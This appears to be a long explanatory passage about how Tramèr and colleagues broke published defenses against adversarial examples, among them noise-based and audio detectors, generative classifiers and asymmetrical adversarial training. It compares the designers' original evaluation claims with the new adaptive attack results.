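The second detector combines a noise test with a check for excessive confidence. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, relied on two facts about natural images that seem to conflict. Random noise rarely changes a classifier's answer, but an attack that follows the gradient can change it in a few steps. The wrong answers are close by, in directions that noise is unlikely to find. The designers expected an adversarial image to lack at least one of these two properties. (The 2020 study lists this defense by its subtitle, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*.)

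The detector's first test adds Gaussian noise to the image and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much. The second test runs a gradient attack on the image and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps to change the predicted class. This test has two versions, one that aims at a chosen class and one that accepts any change of class. An image has to pass the noise test and both versions of the attack test.

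The second test addresses a weakness in noise tests, which an attacker can beat by pushing the image deep into the wrong class. The image then needs many steps to leave that class. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this test would have stopped the attack that broke an earlier defense based on noise alone.

Yu and colleagues found a trade-off between the two tests when they attacked their own detector. These are the detection rates on ImageNet for a PGD attack with three learning rates, which set the size of its steps. Each column has a false-positive rate of 20%:

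| Learning rate | Noise test alone | Step test alone (chosen class) | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it got worse at passing the step test, so the designers called the two criteria mutually exclusive. Their main claim was a worst-case detection rate of 49%, when comparable detectors caught almost nothing. But the detector also rejected one in five clean images and took about five seconds to check each image.

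### An attack loss with four parts

The evidence for a trade-off depends on the attack, which minimised a sum of four losses:

$$L = \lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

- $L_1$ makes the classifier choose the target class.
- $L_2$ keeps the class probabilities steady under noise.
- $L_3$ makes the image easy to move into any other class with one gradient step.
- $L_4$ makes one step away from the target class enough to leave it.

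The last two losses substitute for the step test, because a count of steps has no useful gradient. The attack also used BPDA to approximate their gradients. The weight $\lambda$ was 2 for ImageNet and 3 for CIFAR-10, and the other three losses were unweighted.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an optimiser could reduce all four losses together. They suspected that $L_1$ would dominate and that the others would not affect the final image. In the original results, however, the added losses clearly had some effect. On ImageNet, at a 10% false-positive rate, the detector caught 91.5% of PGD examples from an attacker who ignored it, but only 26% to 38% when the attack used all four losses.

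Yu and colleagues plotted the four losses during an attack and found that $L_2$ returned to its starting level but $L_3$ stayed high. They took this as a sign of an inherent conflict between the two tests. The cause could equally be the summed loss used in the attack, which can fall while one of its terms rises. An adversarial image that passes both tests may still exist even though this optimiser didn't find one.

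### Counting steps without the sign

Another result made Tramèr and colleagues look at the source code. With a bound of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. The difference between these two losses is usually only a few percentage points. (The figures match the original results for an attacker who ignores the detector.)

They found that the code's version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so the step length depended on the gradient's size. For cross-entropy, this size can be close to 1 when the top two classes are almost tied, and $10^{-5}$ or less when the classifier is confident. It varies much less for the margin loss, which would account for that loss's higher success rate. However, Yu and colleagues report using the Adam optimiser for their attacks. Adam rescales steps according to the size of recent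 gradients, so the missing sign may not explain the whole gap.

The detector's step test used the same kind of PGD, and omitting the sign matters more there. Suppose an image will change class once a certain pixel value has moved by 8 levels, and the step size is 2 levels. With the sign, this takes four steps. Without it, a gradient of 1 also gives four steps, but a gradient that stays at $10^{-5}$ gives 400,000. The designers used the number of steps to measure distance to the boundary, but the count also depends heavily on the model's confidence.

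The designers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had meant PGD to have no sign operator. The designers' paper supports this, since it treats attacks based on the gradient's sign as a separate class and mentions in a footnote that other authors also use the name PGD for one of them. Tramèr and colleagues still think the defense would probably have worked better with the sign, but they did not test this.

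### Searching along a line

For their own attack, Tramèr and colleagues dropped the four-part loss. They first ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD, with the sign, to make an adversarial example $x'$ in which the classifier was highly confident. This image would probably pass the noise test and fail the step test. They then looked at the images on the straight line between it and the original:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

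At $\alpha = 0$ this is the clean image, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the confident adversarial example. Every image in between also respects the perturbation bound, because its perturbation is a scaled-down copy of the one in $x'$. As $\alpha$ increases, the classifier switches to the wrong answer at some point. Just past that point the image is too sensitive to noise, and much further along it is too far from the boundary, so the attack searches for an image in between that passes both tests.

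The first version of the attack tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$. This took several minutes per image because the detector runs its own attack on every image it checks. The search also sometimes missed a solution that a finer one would have found. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the necessary $\alpha$ could be below $10^{-4}$. With a bound of 0.1, an $\alpha$ that small would change no colour value by more than about 0.003 of a level, so they may have meant instead that the range of working values was this narrow.

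They replaced this with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of $\alpha$. Suppose the image at $\alpha = 0.5$ is steady under noise but needs too many steps to change class. The search then tries 0.25, which is closer to the boundary. If that image is too sensitive to noise, the search tries 0.375, which might pass both tests. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. If an image fails both tests, the attack starts again with a new $x'$. (The two updates are reversed in the study, which would move an image that is too far from the boundary even further away.) The search must also check that the classifier still misclassifies the image, because the clean image will usually pass both tests.

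This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either. Adversarial images that satisfy both criteria therefore exist, and a one-dimensional search can find them. The ImageNet result matters more because Yu and colleagues had warned that CIFAR-10 violates both of their assumptions and had advised against using the detector in such cases. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a feature-matching attack might also work, but leave that as an exercise.

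### Listening to half a recording

The third detector, from *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018), was designed to protect speech recognition systems. An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that the system transcribes a phrase the attacker chose. The detector transcribes the first part of a recording, usually the first half, and compares the result with the start of the full recording's transcript. If the two differ too much, it rejects the recording.

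The speech recognizer transcribed one of the designers' clean recordings as "then good bye said the rats and they went home". It transcribed the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps", which nearly matches the start of the full transcript. An attacked recording was transcribed as "this is an adversarial example", but its first half alone gave "thes on adequate", because the perturbation worked only on the complete recording. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), a paper on attacking speech systems, describes comparing the two transcripts in this way as the only method designed specifically to detect adversarial audio.

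The designers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial recording a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When it compared transcripts by the number of wrong characters, the detector had an AUC of 0.916 on one dataset and 0.933 on another.

Yang and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks. The first perturbed only the part of the recording that the detector checks separately, and it succeeded on 2% of 50 recordings. The second attacked the two parts separately and joined them, but the joined recording no longer produced the target phrase. The third, called the combination attack, optimised the whole recording and its first part together:

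$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(L(x+\delta,\, t) + L((x+\delta)_k,\, t_k)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the target phrase, $t_k$ is its beginning, and $(x+\delta)_k$ is the first part of the attacked recording.

When the attacker and the detector both used the first half of the recording, this attack reduced the AUC to 0.518, barely better than guessing. The simplest version of the defense had therefore failed its designers' own test. They relied instead on a version that picks a random portion, between 20% and 80% of the recording, for each check. Its AUC was 0.882 against an attacker who had prepared only for the first half, and 0.832 against one who had prepared for portions of a half, two thirds and three quarters.

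### Why an unlimited attack has to work

Tramèr and colleagues thought the combination attack was almost exactly right, which made its failures suspicious. It was designed to keep the perturbation small but set no upper limit on its size. An attacker can therefore replace the original recording with a clear recording of the target phrase. The system will transcribe it correctly, and the transcription of the first part will agree with that of the whole, as it does for other normal speech. Since a successful adversarial input always exists, failing to find one points to a fault in the attack, as it did with the grey squares in the test of error-correcting codes.

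Tramèr and colleagues had two guesses about what was wrong with the attack by Yang and colleagues. It used a single weight $c$ for both transcription losses, when each might need its own. Yang and colleagues may also have made a mistake in adapting the existing attack code, which is complicated. That code first finds a perturbation within a generous limit, then repeatedly reduces the limit by 10% and tries again. Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code, so Tramèr and colleagues could not check either guess.

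They implemented the attack themselves, starting with a single weight, which was enough. They stress that the attack should aim the first part of the recording at the start of the target phrase, not the start of the current transcript. Suppose the target is "hey google" and the system still transcribes the whole recording as "then good bye". If the attack aims the first part at "then", it pushes the same stretch of sound toward both the old words and the new ones. The transcript will eventually become "hey google", so the attack can aim the first part at "hey" from the beginning. To set the aim for the first part, the attack takes as many characters from the start of the target as the system currently transcribes from that part.

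To defeat the random version, Tramèr and colleagues attacked portions of 25%, 50% and 75% at the same time. They hoped the result would hold for the portions in between, and in their experiments it did. Their three values cover the detector's range more evenly than the designers' three, which were all 50% or more.

The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time, so Tramèr and colleagues measured how large a perturbation it needed. The median of the largest change to any audio sample was 46, compared with 41 for the same system without the detector, on a scale with 65,536 values. That is an increase of 12%, or about one decibel. They call it slight and compare it to the effect of simple defenses such as rounding the audio values.

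## Why did scoring each class separately not hold up?

An ordinary classifier only learns to tell classes apart, so it can label a picture as a dog rather than a cat with high confidence even if the picture looks like neither. Two of the thirteen defenses instead score how well the input fits each class separately, and they reject inputs with unusual or low scores. To get a dog classified as a cat, an attacker then has to make a picture that scores like a normal cat, which should be harder than pushing the picture across the border between the two classes.

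### A classifier built on a model of the data

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) proposed a classifier that models how the images of each class are generated. The proposal started from a conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from the region real images occupy. If so, a model that estimates how probable an image is under each class should detect them.

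Their design is a variational auto-encoder, in which an encoder summarises an image as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. In the version that they found most robust, the latent vector $\eta$ gives rise to both the image $x$ and its label $y$:

$$p(x, y, \eta) = p(\eta)\,p(y \mid \eta)\,p(x \mid \eta)$$

To classify an image, the defense goes through the $K$ classes one at a time. For class $k$ it does the following:

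1. The encoder takes the image together with the label $k$ and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution.
2. The defense draws $N$ random latent vectors from this distribution, 10 by default.
3. One decoder turns each vector back into an image $x^*$, and another turns it into a set of label logits $y^*$.
4. Four terms add up to a score for each vector.
5. The scores of the $N$ vectors combine into one logit for the class.

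The score of vector $i$ and the logit of class $k$ are

$$\text{score}_i = -\|x - x^*\|_2^2 - L_{\text{CE}}(y^*, k) + \log p(\eta_i) - \log q(\eta_i), \qquad l_k = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\text{score}_i}\Big)$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the image, and the second penalises a decoded label that disagrees with $k$. The third rewards latent vectors that are common in general. The last corrects for the sampling, because the encoder's distribution $q$ draws some vectors more often than others. (In one passage, Tramèr and colleagues use $K$ for the number of samples, although it stands for the number of classes in their algorithm. Li and colleagues use $K$ for samples, which probably explains the slip.)

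This works on MNIST digits, but two of the designers' models were less than 50% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images when working from raw pixels. For CIFAR-10, the designers therefore built the generative model on features from a middle layer of VGG16, a standard pretrained image network, which raised clean accuracy to about 90%.

Li and colleagues also proposed several detectors. The most effective one measures the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between an image's class probabilities and the average probabilities for clean training images of the predicted class. It rejects the image if the divergence is too large. If clean dog images usually get 99% for "dog", for example, an image that gets only 60% looks suspicious.

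### What the original tests had already shown

These are the designers' results for their most robust version, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images:

| Dataset and bound | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under BIM with momentum | Successful PGD examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 32.5% | 5.6% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 38.3% | 43.5% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 24.2% | 29.1% | 97.7% |

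The MNIST classifier had thus offered little protection in its designers' own tests. The defense on MNIST depended mostly on the detector, which also caught 91.9% of the successful examples from BIM with momentum.

Tramèr and colleagues took it as a warning sign that attacks with very large bounds did not reduce accuracy to zero. This is a fair point for CIFAR-10, where BIM with momentum left 24.1% accuracy at a bound of 0.1, about three times the usual bound. It is less convincing for MNIST, where the same attack left only 0.5% accuracy at a bound of 0.5.

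The attacks in the table ignored the detector. In an appendix, Li and colleagues tried one that did not. It minimised the probability of the correct class plus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for exceeding the detector's threshold. They varied the weight against another of their detectors, which rejects an image if it is too improbable under the predicted class. On MNIST at a bound of 0.2, the results were:

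| Weight $\lambda$ | Classifier's accuracy | Successful examples caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% |

They took this trade-off as evidence that an attacker couldn't beat the classifier and the detector together. Yu and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from their four-part loss, and the same objection applies, since adding losses together can create a conflict that isn't in the defense itself. The printed formula suggests how this could have happened here, because its penalty uses the correct label while the detector checks the predicted one. If the code follows the formula, the penalty rewards images that look probable under their true class, which works directly against getting them misclassified.

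The version aimed at the KL detector did no better. The detector caught 91.5% of the attack's successful examples, compared with 91.4% when the attack ignored detection. An attack that doesn't lower the detection rate of the detector it targets is poor evidence that the detector is strong.

Li and colleagues wrote that they did not wish to claim robustness to all possible attacks, and they mentioned earlier attacks on generative models.

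### Digits misread by chance

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defense partly for its complexity. The defense has three networks, four score terms, random sampling and a detector, and they expected most of these parts to matter little. They guessed that attacking one of the four terms might be enough, and that an attack on the classifier would need only slight changes to fool the detector as well.

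The first attacks, which used more PGD steps and more random samples, achieved little. A much cruder attack added random perturbations to each MNIST image and repeated this many times. After a few thousand trials, it had reduced accuracy to below 50%.

The model's apparent lack of resistance to noise came from its own randomness, not from the perturbations. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same clean image several times in a row, the model misclassified it 5% to 10% of the time. Scores based on ten random latent vectors varied so much that the wrong class sometimes scored highest by chance, so an attacker could succeed just by resubmitting a clean image. Drawing more vectors would fix this but would slow every classification.

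An error rate of 5% to 10% on every image is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which this model had 97.45% accuracy on clean MNIST images, an average error of under 3%. Either some images fail much more often than others, or the released model was less steady than the published one.

### The one term that mattered

Tramèr and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that would work reliably, whatever vectors the model drew. They compared the four terms for the correct class with those for other classes and found that only the label term, $L_{\text{CE}}$, differed much between them. An invented example for a picture of a 3 shows why this matters:

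| Contribution to the score | Class 3 | Class 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | −20.0 | −20.3 | 0.3 |
| Label | −0.1 | −9.0 | 8.9 |
| How common the vector is | −70.2 | −70.0 | −0.2 |
| Correction for sampling | 45.1 | 45.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | −45.2 | −54.1 | 8.9 |

The label term is the smallest of the four for class 3, but it accounts for class 3's whole lead over class 8. The answer depends only on differences between classes, so the large terms nearly cancel. An attacker who tries to change all four terms puts most of the effort into numbers that hardly affect the result.

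Tramèr and colleagues don't explain why the other terms vary so little, but the structure of the model suggests a reason. The decoder that rebuilds the image receives only the latent vector, not the class. If the encoder produces a vector that describes the picture well, the reconstruction will be good whichever label the encoder was given. The decision then depends on the label decoder, an ordinary classifier that takes latent vectors as input. The part of the design meant to test whether an image is a plausible 8 has very little influence on the answer.

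They therefore ran standard PGD to increase only the label term for the correct class. To make the examples reliable, they raised $N$ from 10 to 100 samples during the attack, which is essentially EOT, then tested those examples on the defense with its normal 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST at a bound of 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

On MNIST, that is barely lower than the 5.6% the designers reported. The change in detection was more important. Although the attack did not account for the KL detector, the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST examples and 10% of the CIFAR-10 examples. This is probably because an attack that keeps increasing the label term produces confident mistakes, while the detector mainly flags class probabilities that are unusual for the predicted class.

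### Around the generative model

To get past the detector every time, Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the KL divergence directly. This failed, and it was slow because each step had to work through the scores of all the classes. They then used feature matching, which makes an image's internal values match those of a clean image from another class. When they matched the decoded label logits $y^*$ on CIFAR-10, 99% of the attacks fooled both the classifier and the detector.

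This led them to a simpler attack that they had overlooked. The CIFAR-10 defense never sees the image itself, only the VGG features $\Phi(x)$. An attacker can leave the encoder, the decoders and the sampling out of the calculation and minimise

$$L(x') = \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $x_t$ is a clean image from another class. This attack succeeded on every image.

Li and colleagues had warned in another appendix that a white-box attacker might find a small perturbation that moves an image's VGG features close to a wrong class. They had added those features because their models couldn't classify CIFAR-10 well without them. The features came from an undefended network whose accuracy under PGD was 0.6% at a bound of only 0.02, and the generative model that received them could be no more robust than they were.

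The MNIST model works on pixels, so it has no such shortcut. Each adversarial example fooled the defense with 90% probability over the model's random draws. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that an attack might not be able to do better, because the model also misclassified clean images about 10% of the time. If the model treats an adversarial example like a clean 8, it should misclassify it about as often as a clean 8.

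They tested this by fixing the random seed, so that the same mean and spread always gave the same latent vectors. Accuracy on clean images did not change. They then ran PGD on the label term, now stopping as soon as an image also fooled the detector, and it succeeded every time. The remaining 10% had therefore come from randomness in the sampling, not real resistance. They leave it as an exercise for the reader to find out whether some MNIST examples could fool the original, random version almost every time.

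The result is stronger evidence against this model than against generative classifiers in general. Breaking a model whose answer depended heavily on how well each class explains the image would at least require a different attack. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would work on other generative classifiers.

### One adversarially trained detector per class

The other defense is simpler. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde proposed it as asymmetrical adversarial training, and the latest version of their paper is titled *GAT* (2019). They argued that existing detectors work only against attackers who don't know about them, and claimed that theirs could withstand white-box attacks within a perturbation bound.

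They train one detector $h_i$ for each class. The cat detector, for example, learns to give clean cats a high score and to give everything else a low score, even after an attacker has perturbed the other images to look like cats. For a training image $x$ of class $y$, the method makes $\sigma(h_y(x))$ large and makes

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \sigma\big(h_i(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{for every } i \neq y$$

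small, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The method is asymmetrical because each detector trains on perturbed images of other classes but only on clean images of its own.

The defense can use these detectors in two ways. The integrated classifier takes a label from an ordinary network and, as *GAT* describes it, uses the detector for that label to decide whether the image is clean. The generative classifier uses only the detectors. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold $\tau$.

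Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to survive, and wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The detectors are standard networks with no component that should interfere with gradients. Yin and colleagues had tested the detectors individually, then tested the whole defense with an attack tailored to it. They had also shown that raising one detector's score, with no limit on the perturbation, produces recognisable pictures of that detector's class.

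### A loss that improves while the attack fails

The weakness was in the attack loss. Against the generative classifier, Yin and colleagues maximised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes:

$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose that the picture shows a dog, that there are only three classes, and that the rejection threshold is 0:

| Version of the picture | Dog score | Cat score | Ship score | Original loss | Cat's lead | Answer |
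|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | Dog |
| Every score raised by 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 | Dog |
| Dog lowered, cat raised | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | Cat |

An attacker trying to maximise the loss would choose the version with every score raised by 4. But the defense still classifies that picture as a dog, with more confidence than before, while the version in the last row fools the defense with a lower loss. This is the simplest form of an inconsistent loss. Even a perfect optimiser with no limit on the perturbation could produce a picture that the defense classifies correctly.

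The attack on the integrated classifier had a related fault. While the ordinary network still classified the input correctly, the attack raised the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one. Once the network misclassified the input, the attack switched to raising the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, using the formula above.

Say that the network now labels the dog as a cat, the cat detector gives −3 and the truck detector gives 1. The defense will consult only the cat detector. The loss, however, follows the highest score, so the attack can raise the truck detector's score from 1 to 5 and make no progress at all. (Tramèr and colleagues describe this part of the loss as raising the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, but the formula follows only the highest. Both would waste some of the permitted perturbation.)

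### Choosing one wrong class and staying with it

Tramèr and colleagues rejected an obvious repair to the attack on the integrated classifier, which was to raise the score of whichever detector matches the network's current answer. That answer can change during the attack, and if it switches from cat to truck, the progress in raising the cat detector's score is lost.

They fixed the target class $t$ from the start instead. For the generative classifier, the new attack first increases the target's lead over its strongest rival:

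$$\text{lead}_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{j \neq t} h_j(x')$$

In the table above, raising every score by 4 leaves that lead at −3, so the change no longer counts as progress. Once the lead reaches a small positive number $\kappa$, the attack raises the target's own score to get it over the rejection threshold. If the lead falls back below $\kappa$, the attack goes back to increasing it.

Against the integrated classifier, the attack measures the target class's lead using the ordinary network's logits. Once that lead reaches $\kappa$, the attack raises the target's detector score rather than the network's confidence, because the defense doesn't use that confidence.

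Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Version | Original attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Generative classifier | 55% | 37% |

The integrated classifier probably did worse than the generative classifier because its label comes from an ordinary network, which is easy to fool. The attacker then only has to get past the target class's detector. Against the generative classifier, the attacker also has to make that detector score higher than the true class's detector.

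The 37% is lower than the accuracy of a single classifier with standard adversarial training. If anything, the comparison favors the defense, which can stop an attack by rejecting the image, while an ordinary classifier has to label it correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training, in which the detectors for the wrong classes learn to keep their scores low on perturbed images, but the true class's detector is not trained to keep its score high. An attacker who wants a dog classified as a cat can therefore succeed by lowering the dog detector's score as well as by raising the cat detector's. They suggest that training every detector on perturbed versions of every image might work better, but they did not test this.

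### How much further the accuracy could fall

Neither version fell to 0%, so Tramèr and colleagues had to judge whether the defense or their attack was responsible. They thought it unlikely that a better attack would lower the figures much further, and gave four reasons:

- The defense is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking.
- Its detectors produce recognisable images, as other robust models do.
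- The attacks are simple too, which leaves less room for programming errors or wasted perturbation.
- Doubling the number of PGD steps to 200 and using 10 random restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

The simplicity of the defense and its recognisable images are weaker evidence than the rest, because they were among the reasons Tramèr and colleagues expected the defense to survive, and its accuracy then fell by 18 or 19 points. The extra steps and restarts are better evidence because they indicate that PGD had got nearly as far as it could with this loss. They don't rule out a better loss, and a better loss is what made this attack stronger than the original one. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the estimate is only empirical, and one of their exercises is to find out whether accuracy can go lower, especially for the generative classifier.

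## How weak were the original evaluations, and how much work did each break take?

The asymmetrical defense kept up to 37% accuracy under the new attack, and several of the others kept none. The table compares the claim for each defense with the result that Tramèr and colleagues obtained. Percentages are robust accuracy and bounds are $\ell_\infty$ unless noted otherwise. The "Stages" column counts the attacks and changes of settings whose outcome Tramèr and colleagues describe, including the failures. The count is rough because it is often hard to separate one attempt from the next.

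| Defense | Setting | Claimed | After the new attack | Stages | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.7% with adversarial training | 0.16% | 2 | Estimating the slope from 20,000 nearby points |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24.8% | Under 0.5% | 2 | Aiming at the centre of every wrong class |
| Ensemble Diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | 6 | Longer PGD steps, and more of them |
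| Error Correcting Codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57.4% | Under 5% | 2 | Removing the functions that spoiled the gradient |
| EMPIR | CIFAR-10, claim at 0.1, attack at 0.031 | 13.55% | 1.5% | 1 | Attacking the average of the three networks |
| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | MNIST, $\ell_0$ | 77.7% with 55 pixels changed | About 15 pixels are typically enough | 1 | Including the recovery step in the attack |
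| ME-Net | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.8% alone, 51.9% with adversarial training | 13% alone, 32% with adversarial training | 4 | Averaging gradients over 40 masks |
| Mixup Inference | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57% | 43.9% | 1 | Averaging gradients, not finished perturbations |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4% of adaptive examples detected | 0% detected | 2 | Copying a clean image's logits |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | ImageNet, 0.1 | 49% detected | Under 1%, none detected | 2 | Searching the line between two images |
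| Temporal Dependency | Speech, no fixed bound | Detector AUC of 0.832 | Fooled every time | 2 | Aiming the first part at the start of the target phrase |
| Generative Classifiers | CIFAR-10, claim at 0.05, attack at 0.031 | 24.2%, and 97.7% of successful examples detected | 0%, none detected | 7 | Matching a clean image's VGG features |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30% integrated, 55% generative | 11% integrated, 37% generative | 2 | Choosing one wrong class at the start |

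### Which rows are comparable

Seven rows give accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the new attack at a single bound. The drop ranges from 13 percentage points for Mixup Inference to more than 52 for Error Correcting Codes. These drops are not all directly comparable. The bound for Ensemble Diversity is about a third of the usual one, so its 48.4% was a much weaker claim than the 57.4% for Error Correcting Codes. The two ME-Net results use different reconstruction methods, nuclear norm for the plain model and USVT for the adversarially trained one.

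The new attacks on EMPIR and the generative classifier used smaller perturbation bounds than those in the original claims. This favours the defenses, since they could only do worse at the original bounds.

In the tests behind the claims in the table, The Odds are Odd rejected 4.5% of clean images and the other image detector rejected 20%. A detector that is allowed to reject more clean images should also catch more adversarial ones, so the second detector's claim was weaker than it looks.

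Researchers sometimes convert detection rates into accuracy by counting a rejected adversarial image as a success for the defense. For example, the 17% accuracy that the conference version of the study gives for The Odds are Odd under the first logit-matching attack is the share of adversarial images that the detector caught.

The results for the sparse Fourier and speech defenses can't be converted this way. The original sparse Fourier evaluation measured accuracy with a fixed number of changed pixels, and the original speech evaluation measured AUC, whereas the new evaluations measured how large a perturbation was necessary. It is better to compare each defense with an undefended model, and neither made much difference.

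### Complete and partial breaks

Eight of the thirteen defenses lost nearly all their robustness: k-Winners Take All, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, Ensemble Diversity, Error Correcting Codes, EMPIR, The Odds are Odd, Turning a Weakness into a Strength and the generative classifier. On CIFAR-10, all eight did worse than a model that gives every image the same label.

The breaks reduced another three defenses to roughly the robustness of their underlying models. The sparse Fourier and speech defenses used models with no protection of their own. Mixup Inference used an adversarially trained network with 42.5% accuracy, so it still resisted many attacks after the break, but because of that training rather than the blending.

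The last two defenses, ME-Net and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, kept some robustness. At 8/255, ME-Net kept 13% and the generative version of the asymmetrical defense kept 37%. An undefended network has almost none, but neither result improves on ordinary adversarial training.

In slides for an August 2020 talk at the USENIX ScAINet workshop, Tramèr and colleagues summarise their attacks on the thirteen defenses as reducing accuracy to a baseline that is "usually 0%". "Usually" is fair, but ME-Net fits the summary only if the baseline is adversarial training. In a footnote to their paper, they make the more careful claim that most of the defenses failed to increase robustness even partially.

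Tramèr and colleagues completely broke one version of some defenses but report no attack on another. The unattacked versions are the adversarially trained versions of Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy and Ensemble Diversity, and the adversarially trained ME-Net with nuclear-norm reconstruction. The combinations with adversarial training that they did attack give little reason for optimism, since both k-Winners Take All and the USVT version of ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone.

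### How many had an adaptive evaluation?

According to the study, three of the thirteen papers (sparse Fourier, Error Correcting Codes and EMPIR) contain no adaptive analysis. The study's longer write-up wrongly adds Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy to this list. People still commonly summarize the study as showing that all thirteen defenses had passed an adaptive evaluation, and parts of its text support that reading. Its abstract says that the defenses fell "despite attempting to perform evaluations using adaptive attacks", and its conclusion attributes an adaptive evaluation to all thirteen, although the preceding sentence says "nearly all".

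The authors' totals also vary. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post from the day after the paper's release, Carlini (2020) wrote that only three of the papers lacked an adaptive attack. The workshop slides list nine of the thirteen as having an adaptive attack, which would leave four without. By the same count, the slides list two of the seven defenses broken in 2018 and none of the ten broken in 2017. Nine of thirteen is 69%, a large improvement but short of "nearly all".

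The number of defenses whose original evaluations included an adaptive attack depends on the definition of "adaptive". Athalye and colleagues had counted an attack as adaptive only if somebody built it for the finished defense. Eight of the thirteen clearly meet that standard, because their designers had written at least one attack with their own defense in mind: Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, Mixup Inference, ME-Net, the three detectors, the generative classifier and the asymmetrical defense.

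Two of the original evaluations clearly weren't adaptive. Bafna and colleagues tested the sparse Fourier defense with adversarial examples made without accounting for its recovery step. Verma and Swami ran standard attacks on their error-correcting ensemble, using a gradient that their own code had damaged.

That leaves three borderline cases:

- **EMPIR.** The study lists it as having no explicit adaptive analysis, but the designers' code allowed for both the rounding and the vote. Somebody had adapted the attack, even if the paper did not present it that way.
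- **k-Winners Take All.** Xiao and colleagues argued that BPDA would not work on their network, then relied on standard gradient attacks and transfer attacks. An argument about why an attack would fail is not an attack, and none of the tests was built to cope with the jumps. Even so, the study doesn't list this paper among the exceptions.
- **Ensemble Diversity.** Pang and colleagues ran seven standard attacks on the whole ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues thought that this defense needed no special attack, so the complaint here is about ten short steps and not about a lack of adaptation.

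The total is therefore between eight and eleven. "Most of the thirteen" is safe and "all thirteen" is wrong.

### What the adaptive attacks were worth

Even when a paper includes an adaptive attack, the attack may reveal little about the defense. A simple check from the slides is that an adaptive attack should never do worse than a non-adaptive one, because an attacker who knows more can still run the non-adaptive attack.

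The original results for ME-Net, Mixup Inference and the generative classifier's KL detector look doubtful by this check. In each case, the attacks aimed at the defense did worse than a more general attack, or only slightly better. The designers should have rechecked their attack code after seeing this.

The designers' own adaptive attacks on the three detectors were better. Yu and colleagues cut their own detection rate on ImageNet by more than half, and Yang and colleagues reduced the simplest version of the speech detector to chance performance. These designers found real weaknesses, then stopped or moved to a version their attack was less effective against.

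The way results were reported also made some evaluations look stronger. Athalye and colleagues had recommended combining attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if no attack fools the model on it. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the test images, each leaves 50% accuracy alone, but together they leave 0%. EMPIR instead used an average over four attacks as its headline figure, and averaging in this example would give 50%.

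### Sorting the breaks by effort

The deciding changes fall into four groups, according to the kind of work they required:

| Main work | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Tuning an existing attack | Ensemble Diversity |
| Repairing or rebuilding the gradient | k-Winners Take All, Error Correcting Codes, EMPIR, Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, ME-Net, Mixup Inference |
| Designing a new loss | Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, The Odds are Odd, Temporal Dependency, Generative Classifiers, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training |
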